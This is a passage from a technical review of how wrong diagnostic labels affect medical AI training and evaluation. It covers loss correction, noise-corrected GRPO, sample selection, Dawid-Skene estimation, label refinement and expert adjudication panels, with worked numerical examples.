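MAI-DxO would probably still lead at any plausible rate of wrong labels, provided that it and the physicians faced comparable cases. In the worst case, MAI-DxO copied every wrong label, while the physicians diagnosed all of those patients correctly and were marked wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong, MAI-DxO's true accuracy would then be 80% − e and the physicians' 47% + e. The lead would shrink from 33 points to 33 − 2e, and it would vanish only if at least 16.5% of the labels were wrong.

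A few errors in the answer key can reverse a small lead. The 2025 version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported 78.6% accuracy for OpenAI's o3 model on its own and 79.9% for one version of MAI-DxO built on it, a difference of four cases out of 304. Three wrong answers in the key would reverse that lead if MAI-DxO had matched them and o3 had been right. The two systems differed far more in the cost of the tests they ordered, which was $7,850 per case for o3 and $2,397 for MAI-DxO.

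The grading also adds some noise. A language model scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict. The benchmark uses a language model to make up results for tests that the real patient never had. Like DiagAgent's simulator, this model is given the final diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis in the file could lead to test results that support it. This problem should matter little for the published cases and more for those from MIMIC.

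Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that MIMIC's records came from. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the researchers treat those evaluations as the correct answers, MAI-DxO will lose a point whenever it is right and the physicians are wrong.

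## Statistical methods for learning from wrong labels

A hospital that knows some of its records are wrong can adjust training for the expected rate of mistakes, drop labels that look wrong, collect several opinions per patient, or let the model's prediction override the recorded label. None of these methods involves examining the patient again, so each depends on assumptions about how the mistakes arise.

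### Inverting the table of error rates

*Loss correction*, the method behind the guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues, requires the two error rates, ρ₊ and ρ₋. If doctors miss a disease in 30% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnose it in 2% of the others, the rates form this table, or matrix:

| | Recorded as no disease | Recorded as disease |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have it | 0.98 | 0.02 |
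| Has it | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the true probabilities by this matrix gives the recorded ones. Among patients with a 60% chance of disease, the record lists it for 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 42.8%. The inverse matrix undoes the step. To find it, swap the 0.98 and the 0.70, put minus signs before the other two numbers, and divide everything by 0.98 × 0.70 − 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.68:

| | No disease | Disease |
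|---|---|---|
| Recorded as no disease | 1.029 | −0.029 |
| Recorded as disease | −0.441 | 1.441 |

The recorded probabilities of 57.2% and 42.8% then give 0.572 × (−0.029) + 0.428 × 1.441 = 0.60, the true chance of disease.

Loss correction uses the same four numbers during training to cancel the effects of wrong labels on average, without identifying which labels are wrong. Let ℓ(disease) be the penalty for the model's prediction if the right answer is "disease", and ℓ(no disease) the penalty if it is "no disease". For a patient recorded as having the disease, the corrected penalty is 1.441 × ℓ(disease) − 0.441 × ℓ(no disease). For a patient recorded as not having it, it is 1.029 × ℓ(no disease) − 0.029 × ℓ(disease). Among patients who really have the disease, 70% get the first penalty and 30% the second, so the ℓ(no disease) terms cancel on average, leaving exactly ℓ(disease).

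The errors cancel only if the hospital uses the right error rates. Suppose doctors miss 30% of cases but the hospital believes they miss 10%. The model then estimates a 46% chance of disease for patients whose true chance is 60%, and diagnoses the disease only in patients whose true chance is above 65%. If the hospital instead believes that doctors miss 50%, the model diagnoses everyone whose true chance is above 35%. It would also give patients who certainly have the disease a 142% chance of having it, an impossible figure that would at least show that the assumed rate was wrong.

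For a rare disease, a small error in ρ₋ can badly distort the estimate of how many patients have it. If 1% of patients have the disease, the record lists it for about 2.7%. A hospital that estimates ρ₋ at 1% when it is actually 2% would conclude that 2.4% of patients have the disease, more than twice the true share.

One way to estimate the rates is to use *anchor points*, cases that almost certainly belong to a particular class. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of anchor points required grows with the number of classes and quickly becomes prohibitive. A table for 100 diagnoses has 9,900 unknown rates. In medicine, the obvious anchor points are also unrepresentative. Patients with a positive biopsy certainly have the disease, but they had the biopsy because a doctor suspected it, so their records will be more accurate than most.

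Loss correction can repair random errors, even when their rates are unequal, but it can repair systematic errors only with a separate table of error rates for each kind of patient. In the invented stroke hospital, doctors missed 5% of typical strokes and 60% of atypical ones (those in dizzy patients), or 10.5% overall. Correcting with the overall rate raises the estimated chance of a stroke in dizzy patients from 40% to 45%, so the model still classifies them all as benign. Correcting with the 60% rate raises the estimate to 100%, even though most of these patients' labels are wrong. But the hospital would first have to know that its doctors miss 60% of strokes in dizzy patients.

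### Correcting the reward

In reinforcement learning, the same numbers can serve as rewards. An answer would earn 1.441 for matching a recorded "disease" and −0.441 for contradicting it, or 1.029 for matching a recorded "no disease" and −0.029 for contradicting it. For patients with a 60% chance of disease, answering "disease" then earns 0.60 on average and "no disease" earns 0.40. Under the plain agreement reward, they earn 0.43 and 0.57, so the correction changes the answer with the higher average reward from "no disease" to "disease".

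GRPO cancels this correction because it standardises the rewards within each case, so 1.441 and −0.441 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that any linear adjustment disappears in this way. The paper mostly uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, a case recorded as "disease" in the example would count about 1.8 times as much as one recorded as "no disease". The model would learn to answer "disease" wherever the record lists it for more than 36% of similar patients, which is the correct cut-off for these error rates.

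El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics, with imperfect AI graders in place of an answer key. They measured each grader's error rates on about 1,500 problems with known answers, half of which they had deliberately corrupted. One grader rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. The correction raised the accuracy of a small Llama model trained with this grader from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other pairings of model and grader gained 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

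The smaller gains may be partly due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the reward in ordinary GRPO without changing the division. According to their algebra, this should have had no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one grader and rose by 0.8 with the other. Separate training runs probably differ by a few points anyway.

Their analysis also indicates how many checked cases a hospital would need. If the error rates are 30% and 2%, about 1,900 patients known to have the disease and 1,900 known not to have it are enough to estimate 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ to within 10%, with 95% confidence. A hospital could find that many patients for a common disease, but not for most rare ones.

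*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for grader errors. The first adjusts the reward and requires two error rates, how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. The second reweights the updates and requires only the latter rate, which a small language model helps estimate by rechecking rejected answers during training. Both corrections improved results on mathematics, and the second stayed stable when the grader made more errors.

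An appeal helps when a grader misapplies a correct answer key, for example by rejecting 12/36 because the key gives 1/3, but not when the key itself is wrong. If the record lists gastroenteritis for a patient with appendicitis, a judge who compares the model's diagnosis of appendicitis with the record will uphold the rejection.

Longer training is not a reliable substitute for correcting the labels. When every problem has the same error rates, wrong rewards shrink the expected update but leave its direction unchanged, unless they are so frequent that wrong answers receive more reward than right ones. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it. If noise only slowed learning, more computation should close the accuracy gap it causes. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen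 models by giving them more attempts per problem, and the gap persisted. Improved algorithms may not close it either, since Zhu and Kang found that they did no better than basic GRPO on wrong labels.

### Discarding labels that look wrong

A hospital that doesn't know its error rates can look for individual labels that seem wrong. Neural networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, and *sample selection* relies on this. Early in training, a label that contradicts the common pattern therefore has a high loss (the penalty −log p that supervised learning minimises). The simplest methods train only on the labels with the lowest losses. In Co-teaching, each of two networks is trained on the low-loss cases that the other selects, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. DivideMix separates the labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, then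 replaces the probably wrong ones with the model's own predictions.

In the stroke example, a supervised model that has learned the recorded frequencies would assign these losses:

| Strokes | Recorded as | Patients | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Stroke (right) | 855 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Typical | Benign (wrong) | 45 | 5% | 3.00 |
| Atypical | Stroke (right) | 40 | 40% | 0.92 |
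| Atypical | Benign (wrong) | 60 | 60% | 0.51 |

Suppose the hospital knows that 105 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and drops the 105 with the highest losses. The first 45 dropped are the mislabelled typical strokes, as intended. The next 40 are all the correctly labelled atypical strokes, and the last 20 are mislabelled atypical ones. The 40 remaining atypical patients are all labelled "benign". Before the clean-up, the model gave such patients a 40% chance of a stroke, enough for a cautious doctor to order a scan, but after retraining it would give them a chance close to zero.

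The same problem affects rare diseases even when most of their labels are right, because the model has seen too few examples to predict the correct label. Ma, Hou and colleagues observed this in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), using about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They made 20% of the training labels wrong, using more plausible errors more often. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correct labels in the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correct label in two of the others, and its accuracy on those two was zero.

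*Confident learning* identifies recorded labels that are probably wrong. A model predicts each patient's label after training on other patients, so it can't have memorised it. In the usual form, a patient recorded as benign counts as a probable stroke if the model's stroke probability is at least as high as its average for patients recorded as having strokes. These counts form a table of recorded against probable true labels, which is used to estimate the error rates. But the method only flags cases in which the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. It will miss a mistake that most doctors make, because the model has learned to predict the mistaken label.

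Goswami and colleagues report that most studies remove cases with suspect labels, while a few methods ask an expert to relabel them. Relabelling is much safer for a hospital, since a doctor who rechecks a flagged case may recognise a rare disease that automatic deletion would have removed from the data.

Selection by loss can also fail in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues tried it with half the labels replaced by wrong answers the model had just given. The average score on six mathematics tests fell from 35.5% without selection to 18.1%, below the untrained model's 24.8%. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem were right or all were wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

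### Several readers per patient

If several doctors have judged each patient, their disagreements contain information about who makes mistakes. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each reader's error rates and the true answers together. It has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer for each patient as correct.
2. Estimate how often each reader is right, judged by the current answers.
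3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose readers A, B and C have each judged 200 X-rays for pneumonia:

| Answers | Films |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 22 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 42 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 42 |

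The full method estimates two error rates for each reader, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that half the films show pneumonia and that each reader is equally accurate on films with and without it.

A sides with the majority on 178 films (89%), while B and C each do so on 158 (79%). On a film where A stands alone, the odds that A is right are therefore

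(0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79)² ≈ 0.57

which is a probability of 36%. In the next round such a film counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for A and 0.64 for B and C. The estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

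The algorithm ends up choosing A's answer even when B and C both disagree with it. If its estimates are right, its answers are correct for 95% of films, compared with 89% for a majority vote. It favors A because A agrees with each of the other readers on 68% of films, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If readers err independently, the one who agrees most with the others must be the most accurate.

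Now suppose that B and C trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while A is still right 95% of the time. All three then agree on 136 films, and A disagrees with the other two on 64. The algorithm starts by taking the majority answer as correct. By that measure B and C are never wrong, so it stops there, rating B and C at 100% and A at 68%. More films would not help, because the method counts agreement between B and C as evidence of accuracy even when both are wrong.

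Dawid and Skene's method can therefore correct errors specific to individual readers, even when those readers are in the majority, but not errors that the readers share.

### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

*Online Label Refinement*, developed by Yang and colleagues, treats a model's repeated attempts at a problem as separate opinions on the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the model's accuracy rises early in training even on mislabelled problems, and the method relies on this rise. After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the attempts has been rising from pass to pass and it has been the most common answer more often than any other.

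The method worked well on mathematics. The table shows average scores on the same six tests, with wrong labels that the model could or could not guess:

| Wrong labels | Standard training | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, guessable | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 50%, not guessable | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| 90%, guessable | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With half the labels wrong but not guessable, the model scored as well with refinement as it did without refinement when only 10% were wrong. With 90% wrong and guessable, refinement only returned the model to about its untrained score. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that ignores the labels and always rewards the majority answer. It scored 36.9%, slightly more than standard training with half the labels wrong and guessable, but less than refinement, so the labels were still useful once the model could overrule some of them.

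The replacements were mostly right. In the run where half the labels were wrong and guessable, the model's majority answer was correct for over 90% of the problems that met both conditions. Dropping either condition lowered this figure by about 20 percentage points.

When a growing share of the model's attempts give the same answer, the model is becoming more confident. In mathematics this usually means it is getting closer to the right answer, but in diagnosis it may not. Suppose the model initially answers "benign" in 55% of its attempts on atypical strokes. Training rewards that answer on 60 of the 100 records, so its share rises, perhaps to 90%. "Benign" has been the most common answer throughout, so both conditions hold, and the method replaces the 40 correct "stroke" labels with "benign", removing the last evidence against the mistake from the training data.

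The theory behind the method excludes this case. It assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label, and that learning from correctly labelled problems also improves its answers on mislabelled ones. A model with good textbook knowledge might meet the first condition for atypical strokes. Its correct answers would then have to become more common during training even though most of these patients' labels are wrong. If they did, the method could produce correct diagnoses for patients whom the model would misdiagnose after plain training. A hospital could not tell from the model's confidence alone whether correct or wrong diagnoses had become more common.

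### One set of records, several possible truths

Suppose the record lists a disease for 40% of patients with certain features. At least three explanations fit:

| Patients who have the disease | Missed by doctors | Wrongly diagnosed among the rest | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | – | 40% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

A million more records of the same kind would confirm the 40% but would not rule out any of the three explanations. The records give only one number for each kind of patient, but there are three unknowns: the true share and the two error rates. Statisticians say the true share is *not identified*. A better algorithm can't solve this, because the missing information is not in the data.

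The error rates can be estimated from the record if they are the same for all patients, and if some patients certainly have the disease while others certainly do not. The highest share of patients recorded as having the disease in any group then equals 1 − ρ₊, and the lowest equals ρ₋. But no one can tell from the record whether these assumptions hold. In the stroke hospital the highest share is 95%, so this method would put the miss rate at 5% for everyone. The resulting estimate would be that about 42% of the atypical patients had strokes, when all of them did.

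Error rates also differ between doctors. *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Williams, Kabir and Nakhooda, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of patients with heart failure are short of breath. Cardiologists see 40% of the heart failure patients and record the symptom in 90% of those they see, while general hospital doctors see the rest and record it in 60%. The recorded share is then 72%, and adding more patients only makes that wrong figure more precise. The paper uses this to argue that language models cannot diagnose reliably, which doesn't follow, since such models also learn from textbooks and other sources. But it is right that records alone do not show how much each doctor's entries deviate from the truth.

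Differences between doctors can help if something else is known about them, as in the X-ray study by Chan and colleagues, where similar patients saw different radiologists. Even then, the estimates depended on an assumed statistical model of the radiologists' skill. A small set of cases with answers settled by experts would give more direct evidence, if it included the kinds of patients doctors tend to misdiagnose.

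### Better averages, uncertain patients

Even when the error rates are known exactly, a corrected model leaves doubt about individual patients. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, took five clinical datasets, treated their labels as true, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative at random. They trained models on the altered labels with and without the correction of Natarajan and colleagues. These are the results for simple models that predicted death in 20,334 patients, with 40% of the deaths mislabelled:

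| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were wrong | 33.2% | 19.4% |
| Predictions whose correctness the training data misjudged | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Wrong predictions that looked right | 17.3% | 5.8% |

The correction removed almost all the damage to average accuracy, since the error rate was also about 19% when only 5% of the deaths were mislabelled. The second row shows what Nagaraj and colleagues call *regret*, which counts patients for whom a prediction looks right but is wrong, or the reverse. Regret stayed the same because it depends on how many labels are wrong, and the correction does not identify which ones they are. Any of the 69.5% of patients with a negative label might be mislabelled, and Nagaraj and colleagues describe these patients as subject to a "lottery of mistakes".

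The unchanged regret is less serious than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the definition. The third row matters more to patients, and there the correction reduced dangerous mistakes by two thirds. Even so, about one prediction in 17 was wrong without appearing so, in an experiment where the errors were purely random and their rates were known. In real records, the errors are not purely random and their rates are unknown.

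Nagaraj and colleagues propose a method for identifying doubtful predictions. It draws many plausible patterns of mistakes from the assumed error rates, then corrects the labels and trains a new model for each one. If the models' predictions for a patient often differ from the corrected labels, the hospital can send that patient to a doctor instead of relying on the prediction. In one test with 20% of positive labels wrong, withholding the 40% of predictions that the method rated most doubtful left fewer errors among the rest than withholding the 40% with the least confident probabilities. However, the method requires a correct description of the errors. If the description leaves out a systematic mistake, all the models may make the same wrong prediction.

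### Tests on real medical labels

Most tests of these methods use errors that researchers added themselves. Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on both artificial and real errors. When half the labels on images of bowel tissue were artificially wrong, DivideMix reached 92% accuracy at its best point in training, compared with 77% for plain training. But on one dataset with real errors, plain training did better, with 61% compared with 54% for DivideMix.

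That dataset, DRTiD, contains 3,100 photographs of the retina. Community health workers graded them for diabetic eye disease, and then an expert panel did. More than ten ophthalmologists revised the labels in a second retinal dataset, Kaggle DR+. The third dataset, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and eight radiologists labelled its test images. The next table compares plain training with whichever of the ten methods did best. "Stopped early" means the researchers chose when to stop training by measuring agreement with faulty labels, as a hospital would have to.

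| Images | Plain, stopped early | Best method, stopped early | Plain, full training | Best method, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 59.4% | 55.1% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
| Kaggle DR+ | 67.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| CheXpert | 34.3% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 40.5% |

The comparison is biased towards the special methods, because the best one varies between columns and a hospital would not know in advance which to choose. Even so, stopping plain training early worked about as well as the best special method on the retinal photographs, or better. The special methods had their clearest advantage on these photographs when training continued long enough for the plain model to memorise wrong labels. Methods that discard suspicious labels did especially badly. One of them, DISC, was accurate on only one of the five retinal grades and almost always failed on the other four.

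Ma and colleagues then lowered the model confidence that DISC requires to keep a label from a rare class. With early stopping, DISC's accuracy on DRTiD rose from 44.3% to 58.2%, still just below plain training, while on the other two datasets it slightly outperformed all the methods in the table. They did not test methods designed for medical data, so better ones may exist.

A newer benchmark, *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), covers outlining tumours and other structures in six image collections, each marked by several people. It trains models on one randomly chosen person's outline per image. Its reference outlines come from a majority vote, extra expert labels, or STAPLE, an algorithm that, like Dawid and Skene's, weights people by their estimated accuracy. When the reference comes from the same people as the training labels, a tumour that most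 of them overlooked can be missing from both.

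## Reference answers settled by expert panels or verified outcomes

Statistical methods rework the labels a hospital already has. When most doctors misdiagnose a certain kind of patient, most labels for those patients are wrong, and someone has to collect new evidence. Several experts can examine the same case and settle on an answer under fixed rules, which produces an *adjudicated reference standard*. Hospitals can also use a *verified outcome*, such as a biopsy result, a definitive test or the later course of the illness. Both cost much more per patient than copying a code from a record, so hospitals can obtain them for only some patients.

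### How a panel settles a disagreement

Adjudication starts with independent readings, because a doctor who has heard a colleague's opinion may follow it. Independent readings also show how often experts disagree, which nobody can measure if reviewers examine each chart together, as they did in the COVID-19 study.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had three radiologists read each chest X-ray alone. If they disagreed, they reviewed the image again, answering in random order, and could now see one another's labels and comments. They did not know who the others were, so a colleague's seniority could not influence them. The process stopped once all three agreed on the finding and on details such as its location. If they still disagreed after two rounds, the majority decided. Some other panels leave disagreements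 to a senior expert, and others discuss the case until everyone agrees.

A simple majority vote skips the discussion, which matters most for findings that are easy to overlook. Suppose each of three radiologists has a 40% chance of noticing a faint fracture. The probability that at least two of them notice it is

3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ ≈ 0.35

so the majority does worse than a single radiologist. The probability that at least one notices it is 1 − (0.6)³, or 78%. If that radiologist can point to the crack and convince the others, the panel will find 78% of such fractures.

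Counting a film as positive whenever any one radiologist reports a fracture would find as many fractures as discussion does, but it would also let false alarms through. If each of the three radiologists independently reports a fracture on 5% of normal films, at least one will do so on 14% of them. Discussion is worth the effort when it leads the experts to accept the real fractures and reject the false alarms.

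### Retinal photographs: from majority vote to discussion

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors screen for this condition, diabetic retinopathy, by grading photographs of the eye as showing no disease or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. Patients with moderate or worse disease need closer follow-up.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs. A group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. For the two test sets, seven or eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and their majority decision served as the reference answer. The model reached an AUC of 0.991 on the larger set. In the set graded by eight ophthalmologists, all eight agreed on 85.6% of the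 photographs that did not call for a referral, but on only 19.6% of those that did.

Gulshan and colleagues also tested how many grades per photograph a developer needs. Adding more grades to the training photographs did not improve the model. But when they checked a finished model against one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5 grades, its measured performance fell by 36%. Random errors in training labels largely cancel across patients, whereas each wrong reference answer in a test can lower the model's score. They recommended spending extra expert time on the photographs used for evaluation. They also warned that their model might do badly on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss.

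Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much disease a majority vote misses. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then met to discuss every disagreement, and concluded that 210 showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote would have found 88%, and they identified the other 25 only through discussion. A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs found 84%.

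The ophthalmologists' majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. A specialist went through them and assigned a likely cause to each:

| Cause of the disagreement | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 |
| Image artefact or real lesion | 39 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 30 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 |
| Haemorrhage or no haemorrhage | 19 |
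| Other | 10 |

Many of these errors are systematic. Dust on a camera lens leaves the same spot on photograph after photograph, so a model could learn to read it as disease. The ophthalmologists did worst on mild disease, with the majority grading 67 of the 125 cases as healthy. If training labels contained errors at that rate, a reward for agreeing with them would favour calling a typical mild case healthy.

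Some of the disagreements were about conventions. The specialists found that the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and they agreed on more precise ones as they talked. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

Krause and colleagues could not adjudicate all of their almost 1.7 million training photographs, so they trained the network on ordinary grades. They adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 photographs and used it to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. For moderate or worse disease, the new model had an AUC of 0.986 against the specialists' consensus, compared with 0.942 for a model like the one from 2016.

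Besides adjudication, the new model had more training data, a newer network design and sharper images. Sharper images alone had raised the AUC to 0.960. Krause and colleagues did not tune a comparison model on majority labels, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the adjudicated photographs.

Consensus labels can help a team choose an image resolution. A microaneurysm fills a pixel or less in the smaller images and about seven pixels in the larger ones. Larger images improved the detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. This is probably because sharper images help a model find the tiny lesions that the majority overlooked, and a model scored against the majority vote gets no credit for finding them. A team that relied on majority labels might have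 decided that the extra resolution was not worth the computing time.

### Would another panel agree?

Google researchers took the same approach to chest X-rays. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes a collection of more than 600,000 images. A language-processing program extracted labels for over 560,000 of them from radiologists' reports, and radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images directly. Panels of three radiologists adjudicated only the images used for tuning and testing, and the team published the labels for the 4,374 of these that came from a public dataset. According to RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019), consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after discussion.

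A figure of 97% means that three radiologists who discuss an image nearly always agree in the end, but three others might have agreed on something else. Duggan and colleagues tested this by giving 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
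|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting improved on individual readings for every finding, but discussion added much only for fractures and fluid in the lungs. Radiologists who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For fluid, they disagreed about how much counts as abnormal, and the two panels settled on different thresholds. For every finding except fractures, one panel still reported between 25 and 66 more cases than the other after discussion. This resembles the differences in caution between individual radiologists in Chan and colleagues' study. In one case, one panel agreed after discussion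 that a patient had a pneumothorax, and the other agreed that the patient did not.

Panels of dermatologists can also disagree with each other. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) combined the votes of three dermatologists per case, and used a second panel of three for 620 cases. The two panels gave the same main diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. Replacing one panel with the other would therefore have changed the label in 29% of those cases.

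A second opinion can also leave a label as doubtful as before. Two radiologists checked the labels of public chest X-rays for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 40 of 47 cases where they disagreed with each other, one confirmed the disease on the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease.

Duggan and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the finding. For fractures, counting a case as positive if any single reader reported one gave an α of 0.75, which was as good as discussion and much cheaper. For fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, a panel should first agree on a definition. For nodules, the answer may require a different kind of scan.

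### Keeping the split vote

An image that six out of ten experts call positive usually gets the same label as one on which all ten agree. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, keep the share of positive votes, p, as the label. They then use a version of the AUC that accepts such fractions:

soft AUC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n₊n₋)

The sum covers every pair in which the model ranks image j above image i. The number n₊ is the sum of p over all images, and n₋ is the sum of 1 − p.

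Suppose three X-rays have ten, six and zero positive votes out of ten. Majority labels make the first two positive, so a model that ranks the third last gets a perfect AUC whichever of the other two it ranks first. Its soft AUC is 0.89 if it ranks the ten-vote image first and 0.71 if it ranks the six-vote image first. The maximum here is 0.89 because the six-vote image counts partly as negative. When Lionetti and colleagues rescored four image models on skin and chest X-ray tasks with soft AUC, the best model changed on several tasks.

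Fractional labels can also help in supervised training, because the model can learn what share of experts would give each diagnosis. But an agreement reward equal to that share would still teach a model to give only the experts' most common answer. Lionetti and colleagues note that no one has yet collected evidence on whether training with fractional labels improves soft scores.

Three votes are a small sample of expert opinion, so Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, estimate a range of probabilities for each diagnosis that could have produced the votes. Suppose two dermatologists choose eczema and one chooses psoriasis. A simple calculation of this kind gives a 75% chance that eczema really has more support among experts. Counting each vote as five, to reflect greater trust in the dermatologists, raises the chance to 91%. The method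 can't determine how far to trust the experts, so Stutz and colleagues report results for several levels of trust. In their collection of skin photographs, the leading diagnosis was uncertain in a large share of cases, and grading a model against a single answer severely overestimated its performance.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict how experts would split, because asking several of them about every new patient is too slow and expensive. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses disagreement to compare AI and doctors more fairly. For each of 78 cases, it removes one of three dermatologists in turn and grades both that dermatologist and the model against the other two, allowing each the same number of diagnoses. If all three dermatologists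 make the same error, it still counts as the right answer, and a vote share can't reveal it either, because the vote is unanimous.

### Where to spend the experts' time

The main resource adjudication requires is doctors' time. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), physicians took a median of five minutes to review an emergency department chart. At that speed, two physicians could each check all 15,324 of DiagAgent's training cases in about 2,550 hours between them, which is more than a year of work for one full-time doctor. A million records would take about 167,000 hours. Both totals are probably too low, because a long hospital stay takes more time to review than an emergency visit, and they leave out time for discussion.

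Sending experts only the cases on which a model and the record disagree can save time. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) did this for facts that AI and non-expert staff had extracted from stroke patients' charts. Two senior stroke physicians, with 0.7 votes each, and four medical students, with 0.1 to 0.4 votes each, voted on every disputed item. Whenever the physicians agreed, their combined 1.4 votes outweighed the students' 0.8.

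This shortcut misses the mistakes that a model has learned from the record. In the invented stroke hospital, a model trained with an agreement reward contradicts the record for 85 patients. The model is right about 45 of them, who had typical strokes recorded as benign, and wrong about the other 40, who had atypical strokes that doctors diagnosed correctly. The experts would never see the 60 atypical strokes wrongly recorded as benign, because the model agrees with those labels. They might still notice that the model had failed on 40 dizzy patients in a row and decide to examine the rest.

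Reviews of emergency department diagnoses often start with a *trigger*, a rule that automatically selects visits where something may have gone wrong. Marks and colleagues used two triggers at nine American hospitals. One selected patients who were sent home but returned within 72 hours and were admitted, and the other selected patients who were admitted to an ordinary ward but needed intensive care within 24 hours. Two physicians independently reviewed each of 288 visits, discussed their disagreements and called in another reviewer if they could not agree. They found a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 39 visits (13.5%). With one physician per chart, finding one such case would take about 45 minutes of review among the returning patients and 27 minutes among those moved to intensive care.

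Six language models then read the same charts and estimated the probability of a missed opportunity. If physicians had reviewed only the charts with estimates above a suitable cut-off, their workload would have fallen from 24 hours to 12.2, and they would still have found at least 80% of the 39 cases, missing at most seven. The savings may be smaller elsewhere because Marks and colleagues used these same charts to choose both the cut-offs and the best model for each group.

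The models that agreed most with physicians were not the best at finding errors:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses flagged, returning patients | 86% | 43% |
| Missed diagnoses flagged, intensive-care patients | 56% | 6% |
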